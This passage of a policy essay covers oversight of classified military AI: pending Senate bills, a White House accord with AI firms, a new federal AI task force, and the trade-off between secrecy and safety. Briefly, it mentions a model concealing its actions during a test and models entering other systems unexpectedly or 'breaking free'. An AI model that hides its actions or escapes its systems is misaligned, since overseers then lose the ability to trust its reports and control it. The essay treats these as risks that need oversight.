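S. 5601 is not law. The senators introduced it on 29 September, and it was still with the Senate Armed Services Committee in October, according to the latest reports. Like the defence bill, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

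### Who can check secret work

No outsider sees everything in a classified AI programme:

| Who checks | What they can see | What they often miss |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Classified briefings, budgets and reports | Whatever the department does not mention and nobody thinks to ask about |
| Inspectors general | The department's records and staff, including classified ones | Records that a company keeps to itself |
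| Courts | What the parties file, including secret evidence shown to a judge | Anything nobody can sue over |
| Freedom-of-information requesters | Unclassified government papers, after redaction | Secret passages and most company records |
| Outside testers | How a model behaves in their tests | Military versions, unless the Pentagon gives them access |

Committees have the widest powers, but they often act only after something has happened. In March 2026, according to her office, Senator Gillibrand asked AI companies about their work for the Pentagon and what they would do if it misused their models. She also demanded an inquiry into a suspected American strike on a girls' school in Iran that killed more than 100 children, including whether AI had helped to choose the target. A single senator cannot compel an answer, but a committee can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will control the committees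 from January.

An inspector general, a department's internal watchdog, can examine secret files when investigating a problem, but can be removed by the President. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. Inspectors general also help employees report wrongdoing without illegally revealing secrets. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a rule that would give them seven days to advise a whistleblower who plans to contact the intelligence committees. Another bill, the HALO Act, would create confidential and anonymous channels for reporting misuse of military AI, according to MeriTalk.

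Whistleblower law has a gap for AI because it requires evidence of a "substantial and specific danger". An engineer may have good reason to fear a model without being able to say exactly what it will do. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. This looser test would also protect more people who raise false alarms, but a mistaken report to a cleared inspector does little damage.

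Anthropic's lawsuit made public a good deal about how Claude reached classified networks and why officials excluded the company. Anthropic could sue because it knew about the exclusion and had lost business, but someone profiled by a secret program usually doesn't know about it and has no case to bring. The Intercept's request for contract papers revealed less than the lawsuit, because the oversight section of OpenAI's agreement arrived entirely blacked out.

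Outside tests provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's account of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, made some progress against Fable 5's safeguards, but it tested the commercial version. If a company retrains a model to refuse fewer requests from military users, the public result is weak evidence about the military version. Testers with security clearances could examine that version if the Pentagon gave them access.

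### Gillibrand's bill on military use

Gillibrand's earlier bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656; U.S. Senate, 2026), would make the Pentagon tell Congress more and ban some uses of AI. The bill singles out "high-consequence" uses, which include support for lethal targeting, cyber operations outside the Pentagon's systems, autonomous weapons and the analysis of people in the United States.

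An official at least as senior as an Under Secretary, or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to approve such a system in writing before the armed forces deployed it. The department would first have to test it under realistic conditions, review its legality, plan for its failure and keep logs that investigators can use. It would also have to name the people responsible for the system's use. The Armed Services committees would receive notice at least 15 days before the first use of each category of system or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours afterwards.

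The bill bans the use of AI to select nuclear targets or launch nuclear weapons. It also bans most autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as defending bases and ships against sudden attack. Its limits on domestic analysis would probably stop the naval officer's search of phone records in the earlier example. An exception allows AI to identify a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to a base, but the officer had no particular threat in mind. A statute would then govern the search, so a supplier would not need to forbid it in its contract.

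The Secretary chooses the approving official, so he could pick somebody who wants the system in use quickly, as happened with the officials who judged Rockwell at Rocky Flats. The notice to Congress covers only the first use in a category, so a later, riskier system might not need one. Under a stricter rule, Congress would learn more but would also have many routine notices to read.

Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that Gillibrand introduced the bill on 2 June without co-sponsors and planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill. Her bill went to the Armed Services Committee. The idea of legal limits has wider support than her bill. Senator Elissa Slotkin took the fact that the defence bill's original text already included some limits on AI as a sign of agreement between the parties, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw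 Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). They agreed to let independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended, and to keep their models from accidentally hacking into other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* says the accord seems to have no legal force.

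Only four of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements signed the accord. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had excluded, also signed. The accord covers how companies control their models and leaves the government's own use of AI to other rules.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has four leaders:

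- Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.

The Force has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should have in regulating it, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). If counted from the announcement, this period ends on 1 February 2027. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked the President's science advisers to examine cyber risks to infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of models.

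On 3 December officials met all six signatories and agreed on the deadlines listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will check that its models do not enter other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

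These commitments can be checked, which makes them better than a general promise. But each company hires its own auditor, and none of the listed steps requires it to publish the findings. The Force's leaders know the subject and can read classified material, but Clayton and Michael represent agencies that use AI in secret. Michael also buys from several signatories and led the case for excluding another. The leaders are well placed to supervise the companies, but Congress would still need someone else to supervise the agencies.

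### How secrecy can help and harm safety

Secrecy can protect training methods and details of flaws as well as model weights. A competitor that learns a new training method can build a similar model without stealing any files, and a detailed account of a flaw can show an attacker how to exploit it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration and the companies were preparing secret safety measures. Intruders cannot plan around a safeguard they do not know about, but secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether it works.

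Secrecy also hides mistakes, as Rocky Flats showed. AI developers have this problem even when their work isn't classified. Gekker and colleagues write that when one company discovers a failure or an attack, the others often learn of it only when it happens to them. Classification rules would delay the information further, and it may be useless within months because models change so quickly.

The usual approach is to keep only the dangerous details secret. A company could report that its model had concealed its actions during a test, and explain how the test worked, without revealing the mission or the model's weights. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents as the second most important task in AI security. The paper proposes a shared centre, like those in banking and energy, which could remove identifying details before passing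 warnings on. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

This answer does not cover failures that must themselves be kept secret. If a model mistakes one type of military vehicle for another, for example, an enemy could exploit the error. A few cleared researchers outside the programme could study it, but they could not publish, so their colleagues could not correct or build on their work.

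Defenders of secrecy can reply that people admit errors more readily when they do not fear publicity. This is plausible, and confidential reporting in other fields relies on the same principle. But such reporting requires a recipient with no reason to bury the report, so an inspector general or a committee would be a better recipient than the office that runs the programme.

### A chain of command and the power of a few

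The Pentagon bases its case for deciding how models are used on the chain of command that comes with military control. A company's engineers and executives work under no comparable system when they decide what a model may do.

AI could let a few officials do work that now requires many people. An official who wants to spy on political opponents needs analysts, programmers and lawyers, any of whom can refuse, resign or tell Congress. A model that rarely refuses could replace most of them. If it ran on a closed network and only the official's own office could read the logs, hardly anyone else would know about the spying. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used a frontier model this way.

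One reply is that private control has the same problem, since the unelected head of an AI company can use its best model before anyone outside has seen it. This is a good argument against trusting companies alone, but a weaker one for giving one government office every power over a model, because that would remove the company's ability to object without adding another check.

A better reply is to divide the powers inside the state. One office could run the model while another kept logs that the first could not alter and that inspectors general and committees could read. Retraining the model or switching off its filters could require the agreement of two people from different offices, just as critical steps in nuclear weapons work require two people. The supplier could train the model to refuse a short list of unlawful domestic uses. For a fully state-run project, Hastings-Woodhouse would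 let technical staff trigger an emergency pause and give dissenters a representative so that they could stay anonymous. She also wants a plan for responding to an attempt to seize power from within.

The military objection that checks take time is a reason to exempt urgent defence, since a ship's crew under missile attack cannot wait for a second office to agree. Most of the dangerous decisions would still be covered, because retraining a model, removing its safeguards or using it against people within the country rarely has to be done within minutes. Commanders would also benefit from logs they cannot edit, which can clear an officer who gave a lawful order as well as expose an unlawful one.
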